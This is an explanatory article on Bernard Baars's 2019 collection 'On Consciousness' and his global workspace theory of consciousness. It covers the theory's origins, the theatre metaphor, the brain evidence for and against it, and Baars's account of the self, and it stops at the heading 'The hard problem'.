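# Bernard Baars's "On Consciousness: Science and Subjectivity" (2019)

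## What is "On Consciousness", and what theory does it bring together?

*On Consciousness: Science and Subjectivity* is a collection of writings on consciousness and the brain by the psychologist Bernard Baars. Baars trained in the psychology of language and later became a senior fellow in theoretical neurobiology at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego. His best-known work is global workspace theory, which proposes that the brain has a shared workspace of small capacity that can send the same information to many specialised processes at once. According to the theory, people are conscious of whatever the workspace is currently broadcasting to the rest of the brain, most of which works unconsciously.

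Nautilus Press published Baars's *On Consciousness*, edited by Natalie Geld, as an e-book on 21 May 2019. A 682-page hardback followed on 4 November. Most of the contents had appeared before. The dates below come mainly from a review in Kirkus Reviews, and the page numbers from a contents list on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site.

| Part | Pages | Earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| I. Consciousness Explored | 13–54 | Article in the online encyclopedia Scholarpedia, 2015 |
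| II. A Scientific Approach to Consciousness | 55–112 | Introduction to the theory in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 1997 |
| III. A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness | 113–570 | Baars's book of the same title, 1988 |
| IV. Global workspace dynamics | 571–635 | Paper in *Frontiers in Psychology* with Stan Franklin and Thomas Ramsøy, 2013 |

About two thirds of the book is a text from 1988, and the newest statement of the theory, in Part IV, dates mostly from 2013. The Scholarpedia article is later, but it is a general introduction to consciousness as a scientific subject. A 2021 paper by Baars, Geld and Kozma on the theory and the prefrontal cortex gives a more recent statement, which Baars discussed on his podcast, On Consciousness with Bernard Baars (2022).

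The full subtitle includes the words "Updated Works", and some of the updates are easy to see. The opening pages of Part I of *On Consciousness* quote the philosopher Galen Strawson's *Things That Bother Me* (2018), so they cannot be unchanged from 2015. In Part III, the chapter titles use "frames" for the unconscious structures that shape what a person experiences, which Baars called "contexts" in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). The 2013 paper by Baars, Franklin and Ramsøy, *Global Workspace Dynamics*, had already used "frames". Part II takes up 58 pages, compared with 18 journal pages for the original, *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (1997), though illustrations may account for much of the increase. When Baars posted a piece in 2025 under the heading of Part II's first chapter, *You Are Conscious, and So Am I*, its sentences were still almost word for word those of 1997.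 All this suggests a light revision, but any given passage may differ from its 1988, 1997 or 2013 original.

### A narrow stream in a vast brain

The theory began with the question of why consciousness has so little capacity, and deals with one thing at a time, when the brain as a whole can do so much. People can hold about seven unrelated items in mind, such as the digits of a telephone number, and only about four if something stops them from rehearsing. Baars remarked in 1997 that a cheap calculator can store more numbers. If people hear two stories at once, one in each ear, they can follow only one. Yet the brain has, by the figure Baars used, 100 billion neurons, which work in parallel and mostly in networks that specialise in a single job. Memory is also enormous. In a study by Standing that Baars cites, people looked at 10,000 pictures for five seconds each, and their ability to recognise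 them afterwards showed no upper limit.

In 1988 Baars compared what conscious and unconscious processes are good at. Conscious processes are slow and prone to error, and any conscious task interferes with any other. For example, nobody can deliberately label the nouns and verbs of a sentence and still follow the argument. A specialized unconscious process does the same labelling quickly and accurately, but it can do nothing else and seems unable to connect two things that have never gone together before.

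One of Baars's examples is a conditioning experiment by Dawson and Furedy. People heard a tone against background noise and then received a moderate electric shock. Normally they learned the connection within a few trials, and their skin's electrical conductivity rose as soon as they heard the tone. The experimenters gave another group the same series but told them that their task was to detect tones and that the shock only marked the start of a new trial. These people were conscious of both the tone and the shock, but they never learned that the tone signaled the shock. Baars took the result to mean that a person has to be conscious of the relation between two arbitrary events in order to learn it. On this view, consciousness uses a lot of resources and does something that specialists working alone cannot do.

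### The speech-recognition program

Baars found a design with the right properties in computing. In Scientific American's *On Consciousness*, an interview about the book, he traces it to Allen Newell's group at Carnegie Mellon University. The group took on a challenge to identify 1,000 spoken words, set by ARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. No available algorithm could do this, so the group combined many poor ones (a hundred, by Baars's account), let them share their hypotheses, and chose the hypothesis with the most support.

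The sharing needs a common place, which computer scientists call a blackboard. Suppose one program is fairly good at picking out syllables and another has only information about which words tend to follow which. The syllable program posts two candidate words on the blackboard, and the word-order program strikes out the one that makes no sense after the previous word. Neither program needs information about how the other works. Baars wrote in *Global workspace theory of consciousness* (2005) that such a set of knowledge sources can solve problems that no single member could.

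In his 2002 article *The conscious access hypothesis*, Baars writes that Newell's tradition made no connection with consciousness. Baars made that connection himself, and he dates it to 1982. Kirkus Reviews gives 1983, the year of a book chapter in which he set out the idea.

Applied to the brain, the design makes sense of the mismatch between small capacity and wide access. In 1988 Baars compared the nervous system to a society with one television station. Most business goes on locally without it. When something new comes up and nobody knows in advance who can deal with it, the station broadcasts the problem and the right specialists volunteer. Because everyone receives the same channel, it can carry only a few messages.

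That explains the purpose of a workspace better than it explains why the human one holds so little. Baars and colleagues conceded in 2013 that the limit still lacked a satisfactory explanation, and suggested it may be the biological trade-off for global access. In the Scientific American interview, Baars calls the puzzle a paradox "because I don't know the answer".

### The theatre

For general readers, Baars describes the same arrangement as a theatre. He recommended his book *In the Theater of Consciousness* (1997) as the easiest introduction, and the 1997 paper on which Part II is based covers the comparison more briefly. The stage is working memory, the short-term store in which people talk to themselves, picture places and plan what to do. Attention is a spotlight on this mostly dark stage, and only what it lights is fully conscious, with a fringe of vaguer experience around it. The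 actors are possible thoughts, images and sensations, which compete for the light. Behind the scenes are the contexts (later called "frames") that shape whatever appears, along with a director who stands for the brain's executive functions. The audience, also in the dark, consists of the unconscious specialists, which all receive what happens in the spotlight and interpret it in their own ways.

Two of Baars's demonstrations show how conscious and unconscious processes influence each other. When someone reads "tennis: set" and then "tools: set", the conscious first word of each pair changes what "set" means, without any deliberate choice among the word's many senses. When someone is asked "What is your mother's maiden name?", the answer arrives after a brief pause. The person is conscious of the question and the answer, but not of the search between them. In the theatre metaphor, an actor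 calls out a question, and someone in the audience works on it in the dark, then climbs onto the stage to announce the result.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne had attacked the idea of a "Cartesian Theatre", a single point in the brain where all experience comes together. Descartes thought this point might be the pineal gland. Baars agreed that there is no such point, and added that no scientist of the day proposed one. His own theatre has no privileged spectator either, since every member of the audience is unconscious. This answers the objection but weakens the comparison. A play in a real theatre matters because somebody in the audience experiences it, and nobody in Baars's audience does. Baars wrote that metaphors are always partly wrong and that one should drop them when they mislead. By 2013 he and his co-authors had dropped the fixed stage and described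 the workspace as shifting activity in the cortex and thalamus.

### Contrastive analysis and the word in the other ear

Baars's evidence comes from a method he calls contrastive analysis. The investigator finds two mental events that are as alike as possible, except that one is conscious and the other is not, and asks what else differs between them. This treats consciousness as an experimental variable, present in one condition and absent in the other. To do this, Baars needs a test of when an event is conscious. In 1988 he required that the person say immediately afterwards that they were conscious of the event, and that someone else be able to check the report's accuracy.

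An experiment that Donald MacKay published in 1973 illustrates the method. Participants wore headphones that played different speech to each ear, and they repeated aloud, word by word, what they heard in one of them. This task is so demanding that people notice little more than a vague voice in the other ear. MacKay played an ambiguous sentence, such as "They were standing near the bank", into the ear they were following, and at the same moment played a word that clarified it into the ear they were ignoring. Participants took the sentence to be about a riverbank if the word was "river", and about a financial institution if it was "money".

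The brain had therefore analysed the unconscious word for meaning, as it does a conscious word, so depth of analysis cannot be what separates them. This was a problem for Donald Broadbent's dominant account of attention, in which a filter blocks most sensory input to save processing capacity. The filter saves nothing if the brain works out the meaning of the blocked speech anyway. Baars kept the filter but placed it after this analysis. He proposed that the brain analyses both streams but distributes only the conscious one to the system as a whole, where other specialised processors can use it.

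MacKay's result supports the first half of that proposal much more directly than the second. It shows that an ignored word reaches the language system. Baars inferred that an attended word reaches everything else, and testing that inference required later brain recordings. The contrast also does not cleanly isolate consciousness, because the two ears differ in attention as well. Baars acknowledged in 1988 that any pair of conditions may differ in some further way that nobody has thought of. He also referred readers to Holender's critique of claims about unattended speech. To address such doubts, he collected many contrasts from perception, imagery, memory and action, and required a theory to fit all of them.

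Baars wrote in 1997 that an ignored word can influence how people interpret a sentence they are conscious of, but that no experiment had shown people combining two separate pieces of information when both were unconscious. This fits the conditioning experiment, in which people failed to learn a relation they were not conscious of.

### What the theory requires besides broadcast

In his 2011 preface to the 1988 book, Baars wrote that there may be five necessary conditions for a conscious event, and complained that many discussions deal with "only one-fifth of the theory". Most people who cite global workspace theory have only the broadcast in mind. Baars and colleagues list the other four conditions as informativeness, internal consistency, interaction with a self-system and limited capacity.

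Informativeness means that a content stays conscious only as long as it requires some adaptation. Baars's favourite illustration is an experiment by Pani on mental images. Participants memorised a shape and then judged which of two figures looked more like it. With practice, the image faded from consciousness, noticeably even within 18 trials, while their answers became faster and more accurate, so they were evidently still using the memorised shape. When Pani made the two figures harder to tell apart, the image tended to come back. Baars argued that strong activation in the brain therefore cannot fully explain consciousness, because a well-practised skill is highly available yet largely unconscious.

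Baars uses "internal consistency" to mean that a person experiences one coherent interpretation at a time. If each eye is shown a different picture, the person sees the two pictures in turn. In the distorted room that Adelbert Ames built, viewers see ordinary rectangular walls, and someone who walks across the room seems to grow or shrink. If the viewers throw a ball against the far wall, their perception flips, and they see a crooked room and a person of constant height, but never a mix of the two interpretations. The 2013 paper links this property to broadcasting, on the ground that two incompatible messages sent to the whole system would degrade each other.

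Conscious contents must be available to the self-system, a set of lasting unconscious frames. Limited capacity, the original puzzle, is a separate condition and now includes an operating cycle of 100 to 200 milliseconds.

Baars's list of conditions has changed. In a 1997 footnote, he named five besides global access. He included consistency, informativeness and the self, but left out limited capacity. He added that a conscious event is always shaped by prior constraints and may need some minimum duration of sensory or imagined content. He wrote that global access may be necessary for consciousness, and that some of the other conditions seem to be, but that nobody yet knew what would be sufficient.

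## How does the restated theory explain a conscious moment, and does the evidence support it?

In the 2013 paper behind Part IV, Baars and colleagues argue that the activity that forms the workspace can start in many places in the cortex and thalamus. The thalamus, deep in the brain, relays most sensory signals to the cortex. The cortex also sends signals back, so Baars and colleagues treat the two as one system.

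### From competing maps to a broadcast

Both structures consist largely of layered sheets of neurons, and many of these sheets work as maps. In a visual map, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points in the scene. Some maps specialise in colour, others in movement or the identity of objects. Only some neurons in a map are active at any moment, and Baars and colleagues call the pattern they form an activity map.

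When someone looks at a cup, the brain's maps for edges, colour and shape each carry partial and sometimes conflicting information. Nearly all their connections run both ways, so the maps keep adjusting one another's activity. Patterns that fit together grow stronger and the rest weaken, until one coalition of maps settles into a stable state, a process called binding. The coalition also needs unconscious frames, such as the maps in the parietal cortex that place objects in the space around the viewer. Damage to the right parietal cortex can make the left half of visual space disappear from a person's experience, and cold water in the left ear can bring it back.

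Once the coalition has settled, it may "ignite" a broadcast of about 100 to 200 milliseconds to the rest of the cortex and thalamus. The receiving networks send signals back to the source and can prolong the broadcast. "On Consciousness" compares them to students with feedback clickers, who keep a lecturer on one point until they have understood it. As the receivers adapt, the content is no longer new to them, and a competing input replaces it.

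The paper cites brain imaging of people learning to search for a sound as evidence of adaptation. At first many regions are active, including parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex. Once practice has made the task automatic, only the auditory cortex still shows activity. This fits the idea that novelty requires widespread processing, but the change happens over a whole course of practice, so it gives little evidence about whether networks adapt within a fraction of a second.

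According to the theory, only one broadcast can occur at a time, because two would degrade each other. Baars and colleagues suggest that coalitions compete like radio channels for a narrow band of frequencies, with fast electrical rhythms riding on slower waves of 4 to 12 cycles per second. One cycle of these slower waves lasts roughly 80 to 250 milliseconds, about as long as the proposed broadcast. A full cycle of perceiving and acting takes over half a second, but the unconscious parts of successive cycles can overlap. The evidence for interference is mostly indirect. For example, when each eye is shown a different picture, perception alternates between the two, but this does not show where in the brain they conflict.

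### A star, a coffee cup and a missing word

The paper's examples show why the workspace has no fixed location. Seeing a single star on a dark night requires the visual system's finest spatial resolution. The first visual area of the cortex, V1, and the part of the thalamus that supplies it have that resolution, so the broadcast plausibly starts there. Even this simple experience needs a frame, because a point of light in a completely dark room seems to wander with nothing around it to fix its position.

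Seeing a coffee cup within reach requires a different coalition. The 2013 paper placed the source of this experience around the inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects, with help from maps of colour, texture and nearby space. Baars later shifted the emphasis to the parietal cortex. A figure in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021) places the experience there, in combination with other visual regions. The figure is reprinted from page 581 of a work by Baars and Geld, evidently the 2019 book.

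When asked for two names for flying dinosaurs, many people feel sure they know one but cannot produce it. They can still choose quickly and correctly between "pterodactyl" and "brontosaurus". Baars calls this a feeling of knowing, a reportable experience without sensory detail, and puts judgments, intentions and the sense of mental effort in the same class. The theory predicts that such feelings start in non-sensory cortex, often prefrontal. In support, Baars and colleagues cite brain imaging by Maril and others that found prefrontal activity during tip-of-the-tongue states. However, people in that state are usually also searching hard for the word, so the search could explain the activity.

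If V1, the temporal cortex and the prefrontal cortex can each be the source, the workspace cannot be any one of them. *On Consciousness* calls it a "functional hub", a capacity that moves around the system. Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux's related model, global neuronal workspace theory, is more specific about anatomy. They propose that a content becomes conscious when long-range neurons amplify it and share it across higher sensory, parietal and especially prefrontal cortex. In Baars's account, the prefrontal cortex normally receives the sight of a cup but is the source of a feeling of knowing.

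The star is the weakest of the three examples. In *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014) recorded from V1 in macaques while a picture shown to one eye suppressed a picture shown to the other. V1 activity changed only slightly depending on which picture dominated, and this small change occurred even when the animals were anaesthetised. V1 activity can therefore track the dominant picture in an animal that is presumably seeing nothing. This does not rule V1 out as a source, because suppressing a picture is not the same as seeing a star.

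### Recordings from monkeys, people and rabbits

Baars and colleagues rate the evidence from a 2012 study by Panagiotaropoulos and others, who used the same suppression method in macaques, among the best. The experimenters show a picture to one eye and then, without removing it, show a different picture to the other eye. The new picture drives the old one out of consciousness. In a control condition, they actually remove the first picture. In *Parallel and functionally segregated processing*, a later paper using this method, a face or checkerboard appears for one second before the second picture joins it.

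In the 2012 study, most of the relevant neurons and recording sites in the lateral prefrontal cortex followed the picture that the monkey was presumably seeing. Fast electrical activity, above 50 cycles per second, did the same. These results concern the minority of neurons that prefer one picture to another, which made up 151 of the 1,285 neurons recorded in *Parallel and functionally segregated processing of task phase and conscious content*. The 2012 results suggest that visual content reaches the front of the brain when it becomes conscious, as it should in a broadcast. They do not show that the animal needs this prefrontal activity to see. Baars and colleagues note that the two pictures in rivalry still alternate after the prefrontal cortex is removed on both sides.

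Scalp recordings give some idea of the timing. Researchers show people the same image many times and compare the average electrical response on trials when they see it with the average on trials when they don't. When people see the image, the response includes a small extra negative wave, called the visual awareness negativity. According to the 2013 account, it appears 200 to 300 milliseconds after the image, lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds and seems to sweep forward from the back of the brain. More than a dozen studies have found it. The duration and direction fit Baars's theory well, but theories that need no broadcast, such as recurrent processing theory, also predict an early signal in visual cortex. Recurrent processing theory holds that feedback among sensory areas is enough for conscious perception. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review of recordings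 from inside the human brain, finds the results broadly consistent with perceptual consciousness having its basis in sensory areas beyond the primary ones.

Walter Freeman and others found that electrical waves across a whole hemisphere in rabbits and humans kept stable timing relationships for 100 to 200 milliseconds, collapsed within 5 to 10 milliseconds, and then settled into a new pattern. Baars and colleagues propose that each stable period is one round of binding and broadcasting. The matching durations suggest a link, but many brain processes run at this pace, and they left the link for future work.

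### The hippocampus and patient H.M.

The 2013 paper's boldest prediction is that the hippocampus and the surrounding medial temporal cortex also help to organise the conscious experience of events. Most researchers think that this region stores memories of events but plays no part in experiencing them. Baars and colleagues find this odd, since a memory of an event is normally a memory of something conscious. They point to the region's two-way connections with the rest of the cortex and to neurons there that respond to a stimulus only when the subject sees it.

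Patient H.M. is the obvious counterexample. Surgeons removed the medial temporal region on both sides of his brain, and he lost the ability to form new memories of events, yet his conscious perception appeared normal. "On Consciousness: Science and Subjectivity" argues that his brain may have reorganised itself after the operation, and that standard perceptual tests do not measure how people organise events. Patients also seemed unimpaired after surgeons cut the connection between their hemispheres, until researchers devised the right tests.

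With that reply, the prediction could still be true, but the reply does not show that the predicted deficit exists. Neurons that follow conscious perception could just as well be receiving a broadcast in order to store it, which is the ordinary view of the hippocampus. To support Baars's prediction, researchers would need to find that patients like H.M. experience an event differently while it is still happening, with no delay over which they have to remember it.

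### Electrical stimulation of the prefrontal cortex

Prefrontal neurons might respond to a conscious picture only because the subject is thinking about it. Raccah, Block and Fox (2021), in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?*, therefore turned to studies that stimulate the brain directly. Before surgery, usually for epilepsy, doctors pass small currents through implanted electrodes and ask the awake patient what changes. They reasoned that if the prefrontal cortex maintains and broadcasts the sight of a face, stimulating this region should disturb that sight.

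Stimulating the lateral prefrontal cortex almost never changes what a patient perceives. In one study of 67 patients and 1,537 sites, stimulation had a noticeable effect about two thirds of the time in regions such as the primary visual cortex, and least often in the most forward parts of the prefrontal cortex. Stimulating the face area of the temporal lobe makes the face a patient is looking at appear distorted. Raccah and colleagues found only one possible report of a similar effect from the lateral prefrontal cortex, in a patient who saw the doctor's face change, and it may have been a hallucination. Effects were more reliable in the lower parts of the prefrontal cortex and those nearer the midline, but these were mostly smells, tastes, bodily sensations and emotions.

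Baars has been named among the theorists who give the prefrontal cortex an essential role. He and his colleagues replied in 2021 that the theory neither makes this region essential for conscious vision nor denies it a role, and that the 1988 version made no claims about the cortex. The 2013 paper supports their reply, since it had already said that no location is a privileged source. But they also wrote that the prefrontal cortex "may be necessary for visual consciousness", which is hard to reconcile with saying that the theory does not make it essential. Their evidence was that neurons in the frontal eye fields respond within about 60 milliseconds of an image, long before the 300 milliseconds at which they date visual consciousness. Such an early response shows that the region takes part in processing the image, but not that people need the region to see the image consciously.

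Some of the stimulation results fit Baars's theory better than either side of this exchange pointed out. In two patients, stimulating the anterior cingulate cortex produced a strong feeling of having to push on through a coming challenge. Another patient, stimulated in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, had a thought about a children's summer game but added, "I can't think of the exact game." These reports resemble the feelings of effort and of knowing that the 2013 paper assigns to those regions, but there are very few of them. Raccah and colleagues acknowledge that patients may miss subtle effects, and that a local current may fail to disrupt information spread across a large circuit.

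### The Cogitate test

The Cogitate consortium ran the largest test of a workspace theory so far. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested the Dehaene–Changeux model against integrated information theory. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi, and predicts that consciousness will be found mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and the criteria for passing, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

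The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for occasional targets. Every image was easy to see. The teams used functional MRI with 120 people, magnetoencephalography (which records the brain's magnetic fields) with 102, and implanted electrodes with 34 patients.

| Question | Neuronal workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
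|---|---|---|---|
| Which regions carry the content? | Prefrontal cortex does | Posterior cortex does, and prefrontal cortex adds nothing | Both carried category; prefrontal cortex mostly lacked orientation and identity |
| What happens while the image stays on? | Prefrontal bursts when it appears and disappears | Posterior activity lasts as long as the image | Some lasting posterior activity; a prefrontal burst only at the start |
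| Which regions synchronise? | Prefrontal and object areas, briefly | Early and later visual areas, throughout | The planned measure supported neither |

With the implanted electrodes, a computer could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy from posterior activity and about 70% from prefrontal activity, where the information lasted only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. It could also tell which way a face was turned from posterior activity, but not from prefrontal activity. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded both when an image appeared and when it disappeared. An exploratory measure showed brief connections between prefrontal and object areas at the predicted time. Ferrante and colleagues considered the missing response when the image disappeared the most serious problem for the neuronal workspace, and the lack of lasting synchronisation the most serious for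 its rival.

The experiment did not test Baars's version of the theory, and some of the evidence against the tested version does not apply to his. In his version, the sight of a face originates in posterior cortex, and a short prefrontal response is roughly what a receiver of a short broadcast should show. But the 2013 paper also predicts that a conscious content spreads "globally to all other regions". Participants could see which way a face was turned and could see the blank screen that followed. On that prediction, some trace of both should have reached the prefrontal cortex. Baars could answer that each receiving region processes a broadcast in its own way and need not copy its details. This is more convincing for the orientation of a face than for the blank screen, which produced no detectable prefrontal response of the expected kind.

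Duration raises a further difficulty. Someone who looks at a face for 1.5 seconds sees it the whole time, but a broadcast lasts at most a fifth of a second, so the experience would require several broadcasts in a row. Yet the prefrontal response came mainly at the start. Ned Block (2024), in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?*, notes the same pattern across several studies, in which perception lasted but the prefrontal cortex held information only momentarily. Perhaps the prefrontal networks had already adapted and the later broadcasts brought them nothing new. But then a broadcast could occur with or without a prefrontal response.

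### Whether the theory can fail

In Baars's theory, a conscious content can begin in any part of the cortex, so discovering where one begins cannot refute the theory by itself. Biyu He (2023), in *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness*, argues that the regions and timing involved differ between seeing, feeling, knowing and willing, and even within vision. This variation is consistent with a workspace that moves around. But Biyu He takes it as a challenge to the assumption, which Baars keeps, that one mechanism underlies them all.

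The theory could also be challenged by a clearly conscious content that stays within one sensory area, or an unconscious one that spreads as widely and causes as much adaptation as conscious contents do. Two unrelated broadcasts running at full strength together, or a feeling of knowing that begins in visual cortex, could count against it too. These would be firm tests only if Baars specified how many regions a broadcast must reach and how strongly, and the 2013 paper gives no such threshold. Without one, the theory's defenders can describe almost any spread of activity as global enough.

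Baars also made the theory less distinct from others. In 2013 Baars and colleagues presented the direction of broadcasting, from a dominant source to its receivers, as a testable difference from integrated information theory. The receivers also signal back, but the source was supposed to lead. In 2021 Baars and colleagues called the broadcast "bidirectional" and listed integrated information theory among several that are "in harmony" with their own. In all these theories, consciousness involves widespread, integrated activity in the cortex and thalamus, but they differ on whether broadcasting is what makes a content conscious. Cogitate could test two of them against each other only because their predictions conflict. The 2013 claim is more useful because evidence could show it to be wrong.

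In October 2026, the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen made a broader complaint in the *Neuron* article *Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?* They think the theories have not done so, according to Highfield's *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (2026). They argue that such theories are so flexible that theorists can treat failed predictions as "implementation problems", and that both theories remained largely intact after Cogitate even though the data challenged both. Ferrante and colleagues, whose study tested where each theory locates consciousness in the brain, had already noted that theorists could revise the location while keeping the central idea.

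Goodale and Owen prefer careful experiments that start from practical questions. Owen's team asked a patient who seemed to be in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and her brain responded like a healthy volunteer's, which no grand theory had predicted. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) puts more of the blame on measurement, because several theories share the predictions that Cogitate tested. Both complaints apply to Baars. Experiments contrasting conscious and unconscious processing are valuable whether or not his theory is right, but many of their results, such as the awareness negativity, fit competing theories equally well.

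## How does Baars account for subjectivity and the self?

Experiments on human consciousness usually depend on people reporting experiences that nobody else can observe. Behaviourists, who dominated American psychology for much of the twentieth century, concluded that consciousness was not a suitable subject for science. In 1988 Baars answered that scientists can infer consciousness from public evidence, just as they inferred atoms and genes long before they could observe them.

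### Checking a private experience

In 1988, Baars required people's reports of their experience to be immediate and checkable. The 1997 paper behind Part II of *On Consciousness* adds that people must be free from distraction. Baars's best example of checking a report is an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling showed people a grid of nine letters for a fraction of a second. They said they had seen all nine, but they could name only three or four. When he marked one position just after the letters had disappeared, people could name the letter that had been there, whichever position he chose. They didn't know in advance which letter he would ask for, so they must briefly have had information about all of them.

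Investigators can check mental images too, by looking for consistency. When Cooper and Shepard asked people to rotate a shape in their minds, the time they needed rose linearly with the angle. Baars took this as good evidence that people do rotate an image, though they may be conscious of it only at some points during the rotation.

Baars relies much more on reports of what people perceive or imagine than on their explanations of why they acted, because people are much less reliable about their own motives. In one study, people choosing among identical stockings tended to take the pair on the far right or in the best light, and then confidently gave some other reason.

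Baars also asks readers to try some demonstrations themselves. In one, they try to stop all inner speech for ten seconds, though Baars could manage only about five. In another, they say a word silently, let it fade, and recall it a few seconds later, which suggests that the word survived unconsciously in between. These exercises clarify what Baars means by "conscious", but they are weaker evidence than Sperling's experiment, because nobody can check whether a reader's inner speech has really stopped, and the reader already knows what is supposed to happen. Baars says that researchers can test all the demonstrations objectively, and that verifiable public report is what counts in science.

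This standard leaves out many dreams and subtle feelings, which Baars accepts are conscious. He would rather miss some real experiences than count false ones. He also postponed disputed cases such as blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can identify objects they say they do not see.

### Why people can report what they see

If report is the measure of consciousness, a theory should explain why people can report conscious events but not unconscious ones. Baars and colleagues addressed this question in 2013 and pointed out that a report need not be verbal. People who have lost their speech can point, and some who are almost completely paralysed can answer with their eyes. The theory therefore has to connect any conscious content with any voluntary action.

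They explain this with a double broadcast. Suppose someone sees a star and points to it. A coalition in the visual cortex broadcasts the sight of the star, with help from the parietal maps that give its position. The prefrontal cortex has its own visual maps, so it can receive the star's position too. Prefrontal networks then form a second coalition and broadcast activity that reaches the motor areas that move the finger. The person experiences the first broadcast as a star in the sky and the second as a feeling of knowing, such as the intention to point.

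The supporting evidence comes from electrodes on the left hemisphere of a patient with epilepsy. When the patient heard a word, bursts of fast, synchronised activity appeared across much of the hemisphere within 100 to 600 milliseconds. When the patient spoke the word, the bursts were concentrated near Broca's area, which controls speech, and they started before the response and continued for two seconds. Baars and colleagues suggest that the first broadcast had prepared the speech regions for the second, but they call this account "still sketchy" because it rests on two snapshots. The recordings are consistent with a double broadcast, but because they compare hearing with speaking rather than conscious with unconscious words, they do not show that a word must be conscious to trigger a broadcast.

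### The self as a set of frames

A report of conscious experience needs someone to make it. Baars likes to quote Daniel Dennett's remark that what I am conscious of is what *I* have access to. Baars adopts William James's distinction between the "I" that experiences and the "me" that a person can think about. The "me" is the self-concept, a set of beliefs, such as "I'm very efficient", that are often oversimplified or wrong. Baars identifies the "I" with the deepest and most stable of the unconscious frames that shape experience.

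Parietal neglect, the loss of half of visual space described earlier, shows what a frame does. Nobody sees the parietal maps, but when they are damaged, part of the visible world is missing. Cold water in the ear can restore the missing part, so the brain evidently still has the visual information, but the patient lacks a working frame in which to experience it.

The frames that make up the self are more general. They include a person's lasting goals and assumptions, such as that they control their own body or can trust their friends. People rarely notice these assumptions until one fails. Someone who trips on the stairs on the way to a party, for example, briefly feels like a falling object instead of a confident guest. Small failures are easy to repair within a larger frame, as when someone whose car breaks down takes the bus. If a person's most basic assumptions fail, no larger frame remains,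 and Baars used this to explain why recovery from a personal breakdown can take so long.

To study the self, Baars compared ordinary experiences with ones that people feel are not their own. He took his clinical descriptions from the American psychiatric manual of the time. In depersonalisation, often after an accident or in combat, people may feel mechanical or seem to see themselves from a distance, and the world around them can look unreal. In a fugue, someone suddenly leaves home, takes on a new identity and later remembers nothing of it. In multiple personality, now called dissociative identity disorder, the original personality is aware of periods of lost time. Baars thought that in all three, a severe shock disrupts the deepest frames, and the person's experience or memory changes with them. He concluded that a content must be available to a self-system to be conscious.

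The clinical cases support a weaker conclusion. A person who travels across the country during a fugue presumably sees the road but later cannot remember it. The evidence therefore connects the self with remembering experiences and recognising them as one's own, not with having them. In 1997 Baars wrote that it is as if consciousness itself had disappeared for weeks or months, but it only seems that way to the original personality afterwards. He was more careful in 1988, when he wrote that consciousness needs a self-system "at least if its information is to be reportable and usable". Baars can reply that a different self-system was in charge during the fugue. To test that reply, researchers would need a way to tell when a self-system is absent without relying on whether the person is conscious.

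### Looking for the observer in the brain

In *Brain, conscious experience and the observing self*, Baars, Ramsoy and Laureys (2003) start from the fact that seeing a coffee cup activates more of the brain than recognising a cup requires. They propose that the extra activity belongs to the observer. Parietal regions provide the first-person perspective, and some prefrontal regions select and interpret what is conscious so the person can act on it.

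By 2013 Baars and colleagues also linked the self to the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, and to the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. They cite a 2010 study by Lou and colleagues, who used single magnetic pulses to investigate processing specific to the self. They also mention a proposed system along the brain's midline, running from the periaqueductal grey in the midbrain up to the orbitofrontal cortex. They suggest that conscious sensory contents may mobilise these regions.

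This evidence is suggestive, but by Baars's own distinction, a brain region that handles information about oneself could just as well belong to the "me" as to the "I". In 1988 he warned against using people's beliefs about themselves as evidence for the self, and that warning applies to any brain study in which people judge what they are like.

Clark (2004) makes a more basic objection. He argues that no part of the brain really observes any other part, so experience is "unwitnessed and unobserved", even though it can include the feeling of being an observer. Baars replied in "The evidence is overwhelming for an observing self in the brain". Their positions may be closer than this title suggests. If observing only means that unconscious frames receive a content and respond to it, Clark could accept most of Baars's evidence. If it means more than that, Baars would have to explain how a collection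 of unconscious frames can observe.

In *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, Shanahan agrees with Baars that science can study consciousness itself and not just its outward signs, and he provisionally accepts the workspace theory. But he argues that the theory alone does not give a complete objective account of the conscious subject.

### Does the workspace need metacognition?

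People can also monitor their own mental processes, which psychologists call metacognition. Nicholas Shea and Chris Frith argued in a paper that "The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition". In 2021 Baars and colleagues replied that global workspace theory had included two forms of metacognition since 1988.

People use conscious metacognition when they think about their own experiences, as when they edit something they have written. Metacognition can also be unconscious, with specialised processors monitoring the workspace and interrupting if they detect a serious problem. Baars and colleagues imagine someone looking at a bush in the African sun. A snake-detecting circuit, perhaps in the amygdala, could distinguish a real snake from the shadow of a branch and bring it to the person's attention. Similarly, a misprint may stop readers before they know what is wrong with it.

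Baars and colleagues doubt that metacognition is a special requirement for consciousness. Someone absorbed in a game or a novel is fully conscious but hardly reflects on the experience, and may later find it hard to recall any such reflection. This is a good argument against requiring conscious metacognition, but it does not rule out a requirement for unconscious metacognition. Baars and colleagues suggest that unconscious metacognition may continue during absorption, since a fire alarm can still get the person's attention.

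However, neither the alarm nor the snake example clearly involves metacognition. A circuit that finds a snake in an image is monitoring the world through the image, and need not assess how well the person is seeing or thinking. The reply shows that monitoring is easy to add to a workspace, but not whether a workspace could function without any.

### The hard problem

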